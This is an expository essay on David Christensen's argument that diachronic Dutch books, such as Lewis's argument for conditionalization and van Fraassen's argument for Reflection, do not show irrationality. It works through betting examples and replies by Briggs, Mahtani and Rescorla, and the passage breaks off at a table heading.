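# Christensen's "Clever Bookies" and the Case Against Diachronic Dutch Book Arguments

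## How bets made at different times guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose a person money whatever happens, even though that person considers each bet fair. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue about which degrees of belief are rational, on the grounds that something is wrong with a person's opinions if they make a guaranteed loss look fair. In a synchronic Dutch book, all the bets are made at one time. In a diachronic Dutch book, some are made later, at whatever prices the person then considers fair. The philosopher David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book to defend conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. David Christensen replied in a 1991 paper, "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs", that the loss doesn't show irrationality, because a bookie can make the same bets against a married couple whose opinions differ.

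### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Dutch book arguments treat it as a betting price. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain regards $0.30 as the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell the ticket at that price. The agent is the person whose beliefs are being tested, and the bookie is the person who bets against the agent to make a profit.

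Treating credences this way requires assumptions about how the agent values money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might happily risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both. The arguments rule out such cases by assuming that every dollar matters equally to the agent, so that bets that are fair separately are also fair together.

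Brian Skyrms gives a synchronic example in *Coherence*. An agent puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, one ounce on the same contract for a horse named Molly, and four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. (Gold has twelve ounces to the pound, so these are credences of 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3.) A bookie buys the two single-horse contracts from the agent for two ounces in total and sells the agent the either-horse contract for four. If one of the two horses wins, the agent owes a pound on that horse's contract and collects a pound on the either-horse contract. If neither wins, nobody owes anything. The agent loses two ounces in either case.

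This agent has broken additivity, one of the three axioms of probability. Additivity requires that when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the separate credences. The other two axioms rule out negative credences and require credence 1 in a tautology. Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing in a 1926 essay that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke the laws of probability, and Bruno de Finetti proved this in 1937. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of fair bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose credences obey the axioms. The converse matters as much as the theorem because if everyone were exploitable, exploitability would be no reason to prefer one set of credences to another.

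The argument doesn't require an actual bookie. Skyrms, following Ramsey, treats the cunning bettor as a dramatic device that shows a conflict in the agent's own valuations, though philosophers dispute what kind of conflict it is.

### What the axioms leave open

Suppose a doctor is waiting for a test result. Let E be the proposition that the test comes back positive, and A the proposition that the patient has an infection. The doctor has credence 0.5 in E and credence 0.4 that A and E are both true. The conditional credence in A given E, written P(A | E), is the second number divided by the first:

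P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns exactly E, their new credence in A should equal their old P(A | E). So if the test is positive, the doctor should move to 0.8, but this doctor plans to move to 0.6.

The plan is consistent with the probability axioms. Today the doctor gives 0.4 to a positive test with an infection, 0.1 to a positive test without one, and 0.5 to a negative test, which adds up to 1. After a positive test the doctor would give 0.6 to infection and 0.4 to no infection, which also adds up to 1. No axiom connects one day's credences with the next day's. P(A | E) is a feature of today's credences, so it doesn't by itself settle what the doctor should believe after seeing E. It fixes today's fair price for a bet on A that is called off if E turns out false.

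Skyrms credits Ian Hacking with seeing this gap clearly. In 1967 Hacking called the step from today's conditional credence to tomorrow's credence the "dynamic assumption" of the theory of personal probability, and argued that no Dutch book could justify it. Henry Kyburg made a similar complaint in 1978, that the subjective theory requires only that the credences held at a given time cohere with each other, whatever came before.

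### Lewis's bets

Lewis set out an answer to Hacking in a 1972 handout. Teller (1973) published it in *Conditionalization and observation*, acknowledging that the argument was "entirely" Lewis's. Lewis did not publish his own version until 1999.

A bookie can make a conditional bet on A given E today, at the agent's conditional credence, or wait until tomorrow and bet on A if E has come true. An agent who plans to violate conditionalization has different prices for what amounts to the same bet, so the bookie trades at one price and then reverses the trade at the other.

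To sell the doctor the conditional bet today, the bookie uses a pair of tickets:

- a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true, which the doctor values at $0.40
- a ticket that pays $0.80 if E is false, which the doctor values at 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.40

Together they cost $0.80. If the test is negative, the doctor gets the $0.80 back. If it is positive, the doctor now holds a plain $1 ticket on infection that cost $0.80. But the doctor's credence in infection has by then moved to 0.6, so the doctor sells the bookie a $1 ticket on infection for $0.60. The ticket from the day before will cover whatever the doctor owes on the one just sold, so the doctor has lost $0.20.

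The doctor still breaks even when the test is negative, so these bets are not yet a Dutch book. To guarantee a loss, the bookie adds a side bet that pays $0.20 if E is true. The doctor values it at $0.10 and buys it today for that price, bringing the day's spending to $0.90. If the test is positive, the side bet's $0.20 payout cancels the $0.20 the doctor would have lost on the other bets. But the side bet costs $0.10 either way, so the doctor loses $0.10 whatever the result.

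| Outcome | Paid today | Today's tickets pay | Sale after E | Owed on ticket sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, infection | −$0.90 | +$1.20 | +$0.60 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Positive test, no infection | −$0.90 | +$0.20 | +$0.60 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Negative test | −$0.90 | +$0.80 | no sale | $0 | −$0.10 |

Each trade is fair by the doctor's credences when the doctor makes it. A bookie could make each trade look better than fair by adding a cent in the doctor's favour, and would still profit by at least six cents.

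In the general case, *c* is P(A | E), *q* is the credence the agent plans to have in A after learning E, and *d* is the discrepancy *c* − *q*. The pair of tickets costs *c*, and the side bet costs *d* × P(E). If E is false, the agent gets back *c*. If E is true, the agent gets *d* from the side bet and *q* from the sale, which add up to *c*. Either way, the agent loses *d* × P(E), which here is 0.2 × 0.5 = $0.10. When the planned credence is too high, the bookie buys the conditional bet from the agent today and sells a ticket on A back at the higher price tomorrow. The agent still buys the side bet, which now pays *q* − *c*.

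### Assumptions and the converse

The bookie has to know in advance which way the doctor will deviate. If the doctor's credence had jumped to 0.95 after a positive test, selling the conditional bet at $0.80 would have been the wrong first move, and the tickets would have left the doctor with a decent chance of a profit. The argument's target, as Skyrms (1993) defines it in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, is therefore an epistemic strategy, which consists of today's credences and an update policy that assigns new credences to each possible observation. The bookie can't plan bets against an agent who has no policy and whose credence in A simply turns out to be 0.6 one morning. Bas van Fraassen made this point in 1989, according to *Dutch Book Arguments*, which adds that the bookie can sometimes manage without being certain that the agent will follow the plan, by placing a side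 bet that wins if the agent abandons it. Even then, the agent must have some definite credence today that they will make the particular shift.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, lists two more assumptions. One is that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, as with a positive and a negative test result. Without a partition, even a conditionalizer can lose for certain. Suppose someone rolls a die and will tell the agent either "four or less" or "three or more". Both reports are true if the roll is a three or a four. The agent's credence that it is a three or a four is 1/3 today, and conditionalizing on the content of either report raises it to 1/2. A bookie can buy a ticket from the agent today that pays $1 if the roll is a three or a four, for 1/3 of a dollar, and sell it back tomorrow for 1/2 of a dollar.

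The other assumption is that the agent never mistakes the evidence. If the doctor misreads a negative test as positive, and the bookie acts on the same misreading, the refund ticket pays $0.80 and the doctor also sells a ticket on infection for $0.60. If the patient is healthy, the doctor finishes $0.50 ahead. E must also have a probability above zero, or the formula gives no loss.

Conversely, a bookie in this setting has no sure win against an agent whose credences obey the axioms and who conditionalizes. Skyrms argues that any payoff the bookie can get from such an agent by betting on both days is also available by betting today alone. Suppose the doctor will conditionalize, and the bookie plans to buy a ticket on infection for $0.80 after a positive test. The bookie then gains $0.20 if the patient is infected, loses $0.80 if not, and breaks even if the test is negative. Buying the original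 pair of tickets from the doctor today, also for $0.80, gives the same results. Any two-day scheme therefore has the same payoffs as some one-day scheme, and the 1955 theorem rules out a sure loss from a one-day scheme. Skyrms notes that this makes conditionalization the only safe updating rule in Lewis's setting but does not show that a rational agent must have an updating rule.

### The same bets for Reflection

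In a 1984 paper, "Belief and the Will", van Fraassen extended the method to a different principle. Reflection concerns an agent's credences about their own later credences. If P is the agent's credence now and P₁ the agent's credence at some later time, Reflection requires that

P(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r*.

According to Reflection, a person's present credence in A, supposing that their later credence in A will be *r*, should be *r*. Briggs describes agents who satisfy this principle as treating their future selves as experts. Reflection requires someone who thinks their credence in A tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 to have credence 0.5 in A today.

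Christensen illustrates the bets with rain. An agent has credence 0.2 that tomorrow's credence in rain will be 0.5. Supposing that it will be, the agent's present credence in rain is only 0.25, where Reflection requires 0.5. A bookie offers two bets today and keeps another in reserve:

- **Side bet, today.** The agent puts up $2 against the bookie's $8 that tomorrow's credence in rain will be 0.5. This is fair at credence 0.2.
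- **Conditional bet, today.** The agent puts up $30 against the bookie's $10 that it will not rain. The bet lapses unless tomorrow's credence in rain is 0.5. This is fair at a conditional credence of 0.25 in rain.
- **Reserve bet, tomorrow.** If the agent's credence in rain is then 0.5, the agent puts up $20 against the bookie's $20 that it will rain.

| Outcome | Side bet | Conditional bet | Reserve bet | Net |
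|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's credence is not 0.5 | −$2 | lapses | no bet | −$2 |
| Tomorrow's credence is 0.5, rain | +$8 | −$30 | +$20 | −$2 |
| Tomorrow's credence is 0.5, no rain | +$8 | +$10 | −$20 | −$2 |

Van Fraassen calls a scheme of this kind, with some bets made now and others made later at the agent's later credences, a Dutch Strategy, and Christensen adopts the term. The structure is the same as Lewis's, with "tomorrow's credence in rain is 0.5" in place of E. The same formula also gives the loss. The discrepancy is 0.25, the probability of the condition is 0.2, and each of the two rain bets has $40 riding on it, so the agent loses 0.25 × 0.2 × $40 = $2.

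The doctor loses because today's credences don't match a policy for tomorrow. The agent in the rain case may have no policy, and violates Reflection only through what they think today about tomorrow's opinion. The bookie also needs different information in this case, since the strategy works only if the bookie correctly learns what the agent's credence is tomorrow, as Rescorla (2016) points out in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. If that credence is 0.5 and the bookie doesn't find out, the reserve bet isn't made, and the agent gains $18 if the day is dry.

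If we grant the bookie that knowledge, the betting argument for Reflection looks as strong as the one for conditionalization. But Rescorla notes that most philosophers find Reflection implausible, because people sometimes have good reason to distrust what they will later believe. Christensen's argument starts from this conflict.

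## Christensen's argument that such losses show nothing irrational

Christensen (1991) begins *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* with people who ought to violate Reflection. A bookie can guarantee a profit from them even though their opinions are sensible. He concludes that a guaranteed loss doesn't always indicate irrationality, and spends the rest of the paper working out when it does.

### When obeying Reflection would be absurd

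The best known of these people has just taken the imaginary drug LSQ, which in an hour will make them confident that they can fly. It has no other effects. Briggs puts their credence under the drug at 0.99. If the person is sure this will happen, Reflection requires them to already have credence 0.99 that they can fly, before the drug takes effect.

A sensible person would keep a very low credence instead, say 0.001. The bookie can then buy from them, for a tenth of a cent, a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly, and sell it back an hour later for 99 cents, so the person is certain to lose 98.9 cents. They could avoid the loss by becoming convinced at once that they can fly, but it's hard to see how that would make them more rational.

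The person who takes LSQ knows that their beliefs will change, but Reflection causes trouble even when a change is only possible. Christensen also describes a man who may come to believe that he is the Messiah. Suppose the man gives credence 0.01 to ending up 95% sure of it. He would naturally regard that as a chance of going mad. But by Reflection, his present credence that he is the Messiah, supposing that he ends up 95% sure, must also be 0.95. So he must already have a credence of at least 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 that he is the Messiah, and this minimum rises the more likely he thinks the delusion is.

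Real life has plenty of milder cases. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, mentions mental illness, the likely effects of drugs and the fading of memories of trivial facts. He argues that in such cases rationality can require people to distrust their later beliefs.

The man in the Messiah example could at least obey Reflection without breaking the probability axioms. Christensen also has a case where that is impossible, which Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, treats as the most serious of his worries about the principle. It uses the proposition "I have no degree of belief above .90". Call this N, and let it concern some later time. The agent gives a small credence to the possibility that they will then have credence 0.95 in N. That would be a mistake about their own mind, because a credence of 0.95 is itself a degree of belief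 above .90 and so makes N false. But people do make mistakes about their own minds. The agent now faces two demands:

- By Reflection, P(N | P₁(N) = 0.95) = 0.95.
- By the probability axioms, P(N | P₁(N) = 0.95) = 0, because N can't be true if the agent has credence 0.95 in it.

The agent can satisfy both only by giving zero credence to ever making this mistake. As long as they admit the possibility, a bookie can exploit them whatever their conditional credence is. If it is 0, the bookie can use a Dutch Strategy, and if it is 0.95, the bookie can use an ordinary synchronic Dutch book. So exploitability can hardly be this agent's reason for preferring one answer to the other.

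A defender of Reflection might reply that the principle applies only to ideally rational agents, and that someone headed for drugged or delusional beliefs isn't one. This implies that anyone who will be irrational later is irrational today, which Christensen considers absurd, according to Miller. The person who has taken LSQ violates Reflection during the hour before it works, while they are still reasoning well from good evidence. Miller also imagines a usually reliable informant who wrongly tells someone that their drink contains such a drug. That person violates Reflection for as long as they believe the informant, though they may never hold an irrational belief.

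Nor would it help to say that a rational agent would refuse such drugs. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen discusses the philosopher Patrick Maher's example of a superior being who offers someone eternal bliss if they come to believe that pigs can fly, for instance by taking drugs. If the person has good reason to believe the offer, Christensen sees nothing irrational in accepting it.

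### Losses as symptoms

Christensen accepts synchronic Dutch book arguments, so he needs to explain what a sure loss shows in the cases where it does show something.

The financial loss can't be what makes the credences irrational, since the argument needs no actual bookie and a real threat would be irrelevant anyway. Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the probability axioms and change by conditionalization. Christensen imagines a "Bayesian Thought Police" that punishes people for incoherent credences. Everyone would then have an excellent practical reason to obey the axioms, but the punishments wouldn't show whether the beliefs themselves were defective. Similarly, if police punished belief in evolution, people would have a reason to stop believing in it but no evidence against it.

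Christensen treats the guaranteed loss as a symptom of inconsistency. If a set of credences makes certain bets fair, and those bets together lose whatever happens, then the credences conflict with each other. The conflict is irrational only if those credences ought to be consistent, and the loss doesn't show that they should be.

*Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, by Easwaran and Stern, illustrates the distinction with three friends discussing a Mars rover, which can land only if it launches. Ann (the names are added here) is 40% confident of a launch and 30% confident of a landing. Beth is 90% confident of a launch and 60% confident of a landing. Carl agrees with Ann about the launch and with Beth about the landing, so he is more confident that the rover will land than that it will launch. He will sell a $100 ticket on the launch for $45 and buy a $100 ticket on the landing for $55,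 and he will lose at least $10.

Carl's friends Ann and Beth are each coherent, and each holds one of his two opinions. A bookie could buy the launch ticket from Ann and sell the landing ticket to Beth at Carl's prices, and together they would lose as much as Carl. But nobody would say that Ann or Beth had made a mistake, whereas Carl has made one because he holds both opinions at the same time.

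Christensen acknowledges in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* that his 1991 paper doesn't explain what kind of inconsistency a Dutch book reveals. Ramsey and Skyrms had located it in the agent's preferences. Christensen objects that a being with beliefs but no preferences would still be making a mistake if it thought P more likely than "P or Q". He proposes instead that a credence "sanctions" a bet as fair, meaning that, other things being equal, someone with that credence ought to judge the bet fair, whether or not they would ever place it. If a single set of beliefs sanctions bets that together guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs.

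*Dutch Book Arguments* points out a difficulty with this account, which is that credences can sanction two bets separately without sanctioning both together, as with the man who needs his bus fare. In 2004 Christensen restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. The entry objects that the fault may then lie in the combination of an agent's beliefs and preferences, and not in the beliefs alone. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep preferences out of the argument, but it applies to synchronic Dutch books as well, so it does not help defend the diachronic ones.

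### A couple and a bookie

Christensen's example of a loss that shows no irrationality is the Double Agent Dutch Book. A husband's credence in rain is 25%, and his wife's is 50%. While they are out shopping, a bookie offers the husband a bet that it will not rain, in which he puts up $3 against the bookie's $1. He considers this fair and accepts. The bookie then offers the wife a bet that it will rain, at $2 against $2, which she also considers fair.

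| Outcome | Husband's bet | Wife's bet | Couple's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The couple is certain to lose $1, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that one of them is irrational, or that they should have agreed on a credence in rain before leaving the house. They may have seen different forecasts, or given the same forecast different weight. Easwaran and Stern agree that people are under no general pressure to share each other's credences, though they think couples with shared aims sometimes should coordinate. Because the couple share their finances, they bear the whole loss together, just as a single person bears both earlier and later losses, but this doesn't make their disagreement about the weather a mistake.

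As Miller notes, replacing the agent's later self with a second person converts a Dutch Strategy into a Double Agent Dutch Book. The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose the husband is alone, with credence 25% in rain at the weekend, and a bookie knows that his credence will rise to 50% by Friday. The bookie makes the husband's bet with him now and the wife's bet with him on Friday, and is again guaranteed to win $1. If the bookie knew that the husband's credence would fall, the bookie would take the opposite side of each bet.

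A prescient bookie like this can profit from any change of mind, however good the reasons for it. If a guaranteed loss were enough to show irrationality, the bookie's bets would support what Christensen calls Calcification, a principle that forbids people ever to change their credences.

Conditionalizing is no protection. The doctor waiting for a test result has credence 0.5 that it will be positive. A bookie who already knows that it is positive can buy a $1 ticket on a positive result from the doctor for $0.50, and sell it back for $1 once the doctor has heard the news. The doctor loses $0.50 by learning something true and responding exactly as conditionalization requires. (The converse result for conditionalizers doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the bookie plans the bets without knowing what the evidence will be.)

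### The objection from present beliefs

The obvious objection is that the prescient bookie knows something the agent doesn't, while the bookie who bets against a violator of Reflection has no such advantage. In the rain example, the bookie makes the first two bets without knowing what the agent's credence will be tomorrow, and ends up $2 ahead whether or not it is 0.5.

Reflection also applies only to the agent's current credences, so it seems the inconsistency must lie within them, where everyone agrees that inconsistency is a fault. The couple's case seems different, because the bookie there profits from an actual disagreement between two people.

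Christensen answers with another version of the couple, the Double Agent Dutch Strategy, in which the husband doesn't know what his wife thinks about the weather. He has credence 0.2 that her credence in rain is 0.5, and his own credence in rain, conditional on hers being 0.5, is only 0.25. The bookie offers him the side bet and the conditional bet from the rain example, at the same stakes, but with his wife's credence in place of his own later one. The bookie then finds the wife and offers her the reserve bet if her credence in rain is 0.5. Otherwise the bookie makes no further bets. The couple loses $2 in every case.

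Everything that the objection said about Reflection is true here as well. The bookie wins whatever the wife believes, and the only person out of line is the husband, who holds all of his credences at one time. So the bets should support a principle that Christensen calls Solidarity:

P_husband(A | P_wife(A) = *r*) = *r*.

Solidarity requires the husband's credence in something to be *r*, on the supposition that his wife's credence in it is *r*. He would therefore have to defer to her completely on every subject, even if he knew she was unreliable about it. If she had taken LSQ, he would have to become nearly certain that she could fly as soon as he learned that she thought so. Solidarity is plainly not a requirement of rationality, yet the betting argument for it is the same as the one for Reflection.

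The objection wrongly assumes that the bookie can do without the second set of beliefs. The husband's bets can't guarantee a loss by themselves, because his credences obey the axioms. The bookie has a plan for every credence the wife might have, but each plan relies on her accepting a bet that only her credence makes fair. Likewise, in the original rain example, the bookie needs a bet that only tomorrow's credence makes fair.

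### The argument and its reach

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A Dutch book reveals an inconsistency in the whole set of credences that make its bets fair.
2. An inconsistency in a set of credences is a fault only if the credences in that set ought to be consistent with each other.
3. Credences that belong to different people don't in general have to be consistent with each other, even when a bookie can profit from the difference.
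4. A diachronic Dutch book relies on credences that one person holds at different times.
5. The sure loss gives no more reason to think that one person's credences at different times ought to be consistent than it gives in the case of two people.
6. So a diachronic Dutch book doesn't by itself show that anyone is irrational.

The fifth step allows that there may be some other reason why a person's earlier and later credences should fit together. Christensen argues that the bets don't provide one, because anyone who uses them to argue for a rule about changing beliefs must already assume that the beliefs before and after the change should be consistent.

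Christensen's objection doesn't apply to synchronic Dutch books because, as Easwaran and Stern explain, they exploit a single state of belief. Lewis's Dutch book instead depends on beliefs at different times, since the doctor who plans to violate conditionalization sells the last ticket for $0.60, which is a fair price only by tomorrow's credence. Lewis's bets therefore don't support conditionalization, but that doesn't make it false, and Christensen still considers it an attractive rule. The drugged person's new belief in LSQ is irrational, and it also violates conditionalization because no evidence justified the change, so LSQ is not a counterexample to the rule.

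In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen looks for a way to support the rule without any later bets. Suppose the doctor endorses 0.6 as the reasonable credence to have after a positive test, rather than merely expecting to move to it. Christensen suggests that this endorsement may sanction a conditional bet on infection today at $0.60. The doctor's present conditional credence sanctions the same bet at $0.80. A bookie can sell the doctor the bet at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one on the same day. With Lewis's side bet added, the doctor again loses $0.10 whatever the result.

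Christensen considers this argument weaker than the one for the probability axioms. Endorsing a rule less obviously sanctions bets than having a credence does, and he isn't sure exactly what the right kind of endorsement would be. He also tries treating the endorsement as a belief that the rule produces the right credences for each piece of evidence. The inconsistency then lies entirely within the doctor's present beliefs, although the sure loss again requires assumptions about what the doctor will learn. Neither version supports Reflection, because someone who expects LSQ to convince them that they can fly doesn't endorse that belief.

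## Whether the case for conditionalization survives if Reflection fails

If Reflection is absurd, the betting argument for it must be flawed, and Lewis's argument for conditionalization uses almost the same bets. A defender of Lewis can either accept Reflection or find a flaw in the argument for Reflection that Lewis's argument doesn't share.

### Van Fraassen's defence of Reflection

Van Fraassen accepts Reflection, and his defence of it rests on voluntarism. On this view, someone who says that rain seems 70% likely to them is undertaking a commitment, much as they would by making a promise. According to the rival view, descriptivism, they are describing their own mind. Someone who says that they probably won't come to dinner, even supposing that tomorrow they promise to come, undermines their own promise in advance. In "Belief and the Will", van Fraassen argues that people who violate Reflection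 undermine their own opinions in the same way.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, compares the critics' examples to Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would derange him. A voluntarist could say that the confidence LSQ produces is only a symptom, not a commitment the person can now stand behind. But then Reflection covers only the later opinions a person already trusts, which is roughly what its critics would allow. If the drugged confidence does count as a commitment, the comparison with promising doesn't help much either. People can sensibly expect to break a promise they make while drugged, and this doesn't make their sober promises worthless.

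Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock argued in 1994 that descriptivism can make sense of Reflection and that voluntarism is not especially well suited to it. They thought Reflection correctly describes a mildly idealized person they called Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports something, but he corrects his mistakes when he notices them. He expects to overestimate as much as he underestimates, so he expects his later credences to be right on average. Briggs objects that most people know of faults in themselves that they can't correct, so for them to copy Joe would be like copying an angel's policy of never apologizing.

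Van Fraassen accepts Reflection without treating conditionalization as a requirement. According to Kvanvig's *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, van Fraassen holds that a rational person need not follow any rule for revising beliefs, but that anyone who does follow one must follow a Bayesian rule. Weiss (2026) takes a similar position in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, a physics dissertation that treats quantum theory as a guide for an agent placing bets. Weiss derives Reflection from the demand to avoid a sure loss, but denies that coherence alone compels anyone to conditionalize.

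Accepting conditionalization while rejecting Reflection is less strange than it sounds. Reflection concerns what an agent thinks today, whereas Lewis's argument concerns agents with an update policy, since a bookie can't plan the bets without one. But Weiss's derivation also applies to Christensen's LSQ case, with the same absurd result.

### From conditionalization to Reflection

Van Fraassen (1995) defends Reflection without relying on betting. He argues that anyone who conditionalizes must also obey Reflection. If he is right, we cannot keep conditionalization and drop Reflection.

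The doctor waiting for a test result shows why this is tempting. Suppose the doctor is sure to conditionalize, and only a positive test would bring their credence in an infection to 0.8. Then their credence in an infection given that tomorrow's credence will be 0.8 is the same as their credence given a positive test, which is already 0.8. If several results would each lead to 0.8, the doctor's credence given that one of them occurs is an average of those values, so it is still 0.8.

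Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2007 that this works only for agents who are certain that they will conditionalize and that they will know their own credences afterwards. As Briggs summarizes the reply, van Fraassen confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with the opinions they think they might reach. In the earlier example, an informant wrongly tells a person that their drink contains a drug like LSQ. That person may conditionalize perfectly throughout, but they violate Reflection as long as they believe the informant.

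Briggs builds the missing certainty into a weaker principle, Qualified Reflection. An agent must obey Reflection if they are certain of two things:

- They will conditionalize on whatever evidence they get.
- That evidence will be true.

This follows from the probability axioms, without any appeal to bets, given that the agent knows their present credences, the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, and the agent can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

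The qualification deals with most of the counterexamples that other philosophers have added to Christensen's. William Talbott imagines someone eating spaghetti who expects to forget the meal. Later they will have credence 0.1 that they ate spaghetti that evening, because they will remember only that they have it on 10% of evenings. Reflection therefore requires them to have credence 0.1 now, with the spaghetti in front of them.

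In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks take a traveller to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a coin toss. If they go by sea, the monks will replace the traveller's memories with memories of the mountains. A traveller who goes by the mountains will keep accurate memories, but on arrival will have no reason to trust them, and so will have credence 1/2 in having come that way. Reflection therefore requires credence 1/2 even while the traveller can see the mountains. Neither the diner nor the traveller expects to conditionalize, so Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to them.

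Briggs also gives a formula for people who partly trust their later selves:

P(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*.

Here *D* is the amount by which the agent expects *r* to exceed the credence they would reach by conditionalizing on true evidence. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. Either way, he is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he says. Supposing that you later become certain of heads, Reflection requires your credence in heads now to be 1. The sensible credence is 0.95, because Persi has a 0.9 chance of knowing and a 0.05 chance of guessing correctly, so *D* is 0.05. For the person who has taken LSQ, whose credence is 0.001 now and will be 0.99 later, *D* is 0.989.

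The remaining counterexample, from Luc Bovens, involves a scientist at a small-town university who believes they have made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within months, and for good reason. Briggs thinks this scientist should obey Reflection, provided they expect the later evidence to be true and not misleading. This seems right, because someone who expects good evidence against a hypothesis already has a reason to be less confident in it.

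### Incoherence and self-doubt

Qualified Reflection explains who should obey Reflection, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the bets against everyone else. To explain that, Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a proposition and its negation is incoherent, because their beliefs can't all be true. Someone who merely believes that they hold two such beliefs is also bound to be wrong about something, but what they suppose about themselves isn't contradictory, since people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs.

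Briggs proposes a "suppositional test" to tell whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence or only self-doubt. The bets in an ordinary Dutch book must lose the agent money in every situation where the agent's credences would make those bets fair. Briggs instead keeps the bets the agent actually makes and checks how they would pay in situations where the agent's credences were different. The agent is incoherent if the bets lose in those situations too, and only self-doubting if they would win in some of them.

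If the agent who violates Reflection about rain turns out not to have a credence of 0.5 tomorrow, they will have made the side bet and the conditional bet, but not the reserve bet. If those two bets stood but tomorrow's credence were 0.5 and the day were dry, the agent would win $8 on the side bet and $10 on the conditional bet. Since the bets could have made $18, the agent is self-doubting.

The doctor, by contrast, is incoherent by Briggs's criterion, not only self-doubting. Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that the agent can't mistake the evidence, and considers only situations in which whatever the agent has learned is true. If the test is negative, the doctor has spent $0.90 on tickets that pay $0.80, and loses $0.10 in every situation where the test is negative. The same tickets would have paid $1.20, for a profit of $0.30, if the test had been positive and the patient infected, but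 that situation is excluded because the doctor has learned that the test is negative. After a positive test, the doctor also loses $0.10 in every remaining situation.

The verdict depends on which facts count as evidence, and Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, uses this to object to Briggs. People sometimes know their own credences. If the rain agent will know tomorrow whether their credence is 0.5, that fact is part of their evidence, and the test must hold it fixed. This rules out the situation in which they gain $18. They lose $2 in every remaining situation, so they are incoherent by Briggs's test.

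But knowing one's own mind can hardly make a person incoherent. Mahtani makes this point with a version of the spaghetti case in which the diner only suspects that they will forget the meal. Someone will later offer them a bet on what they ate, which will reveal their own credence to them. Their doubt about their memory is as reasonable as it was before.

Briggs accepted the verdict in correspondence that Mahtani quotes, replying that a true conditionalizer must be certain that they will conditionalize, and that doing so by luck isn't enough. Mahtani thinks this sets the standard too high. A chess spectator might hear from a master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves, then quickly and correctly work out which player it is without being quite certain of their reasoning. It would be unreasonable to call the spectator incoherent. The reply also gives up the distinction that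 Briggs set out to draw, because merely suspecting that one will fail to conditionalize now counts as incoherence. Mahtani concludes in this paper that the two betting arguments fail together.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, tries to separate them differently. Logicians call a set of sentences inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Mahtani applies the same standard to bets, so an agent is incoherent only if the bets lose under every interpretation of the sentences in them. A man with credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals loses ten pence per pound staked, and would still lose it if "whales" meant "fish".

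The bets against the rain agent, by contrast, lose only if "tomorrow's credence in rain is 0.5" has its usual meaning. Under another interpretation of "credence", the sentence can be true when the agent's actual credence is not 0.5. The conditional bet is then in force without the reserve bet to offset it, and the agent wins $18 if it doesn't rain. According to Mahtani, the bets against someone who violates conditionalization lose under every interpretation, provided the bookie is allowed to know the person's update policy.

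Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. If the words meant something else, the agent would be making a different bet, and we could learn nothing about the original bet from its payoff. Mahtani's result for conditionalization also requires the agent's evidence to stay true under reinterpretation. If "the test is positive" could mean something false while the doctor remained certain of it, the doctor could gain $0.50, just as when they misread the test.

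Mahtani does not claim to have vindicated Lewis. Conditionalization seems to require that people never forget anything, since someone certain today that they are eating meatballs must still be certain of it a year later. A weaker rule would apply only to people who have lost no evidence. The bets support one rule or the other depending on whether the bookie may know how the agent will respond to new evidence after forgetting some of the old, a question Mahtani leaves open.

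### What the bookie has to know

According to Rescorla, van Fraassen's argument is flawed because it assumes that the bookie has infallible access to the agent's later credences. Otherwise the agent could profit. In the rain example, an agent whose credence tomorrow is 0.5 gains $18 on a dry day if the bookie gets that credence wrong.

A defender might answer that the agent surely knows their own credence, and that the bookie may know whatever the agent knows. Rescorla denies that the agent must know it. A defence lawyer who is privately confident that a client is guilty may convince himself that he is not confident. Nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence is exactly 0.5 or very slightly less.

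Lewis's argument needs a similar assumption, that neither the doctor nor the bookie will misread the test, but in this case Rescorla can repair the bets. The bookie makes the same bets as before on the first day. On the second day, whatever they think the result was, the bookie buys a ticket on infection from the doctor for $0.60, with the sale cancelled if the test was in fact negative. A doctor who is certain the result was positive considers this fair, and one who is certain it was negative expects the sale to be cancelled and so has no objection.

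| What is true | First-day conditional bet | Side bet | Second-day sale | Net |
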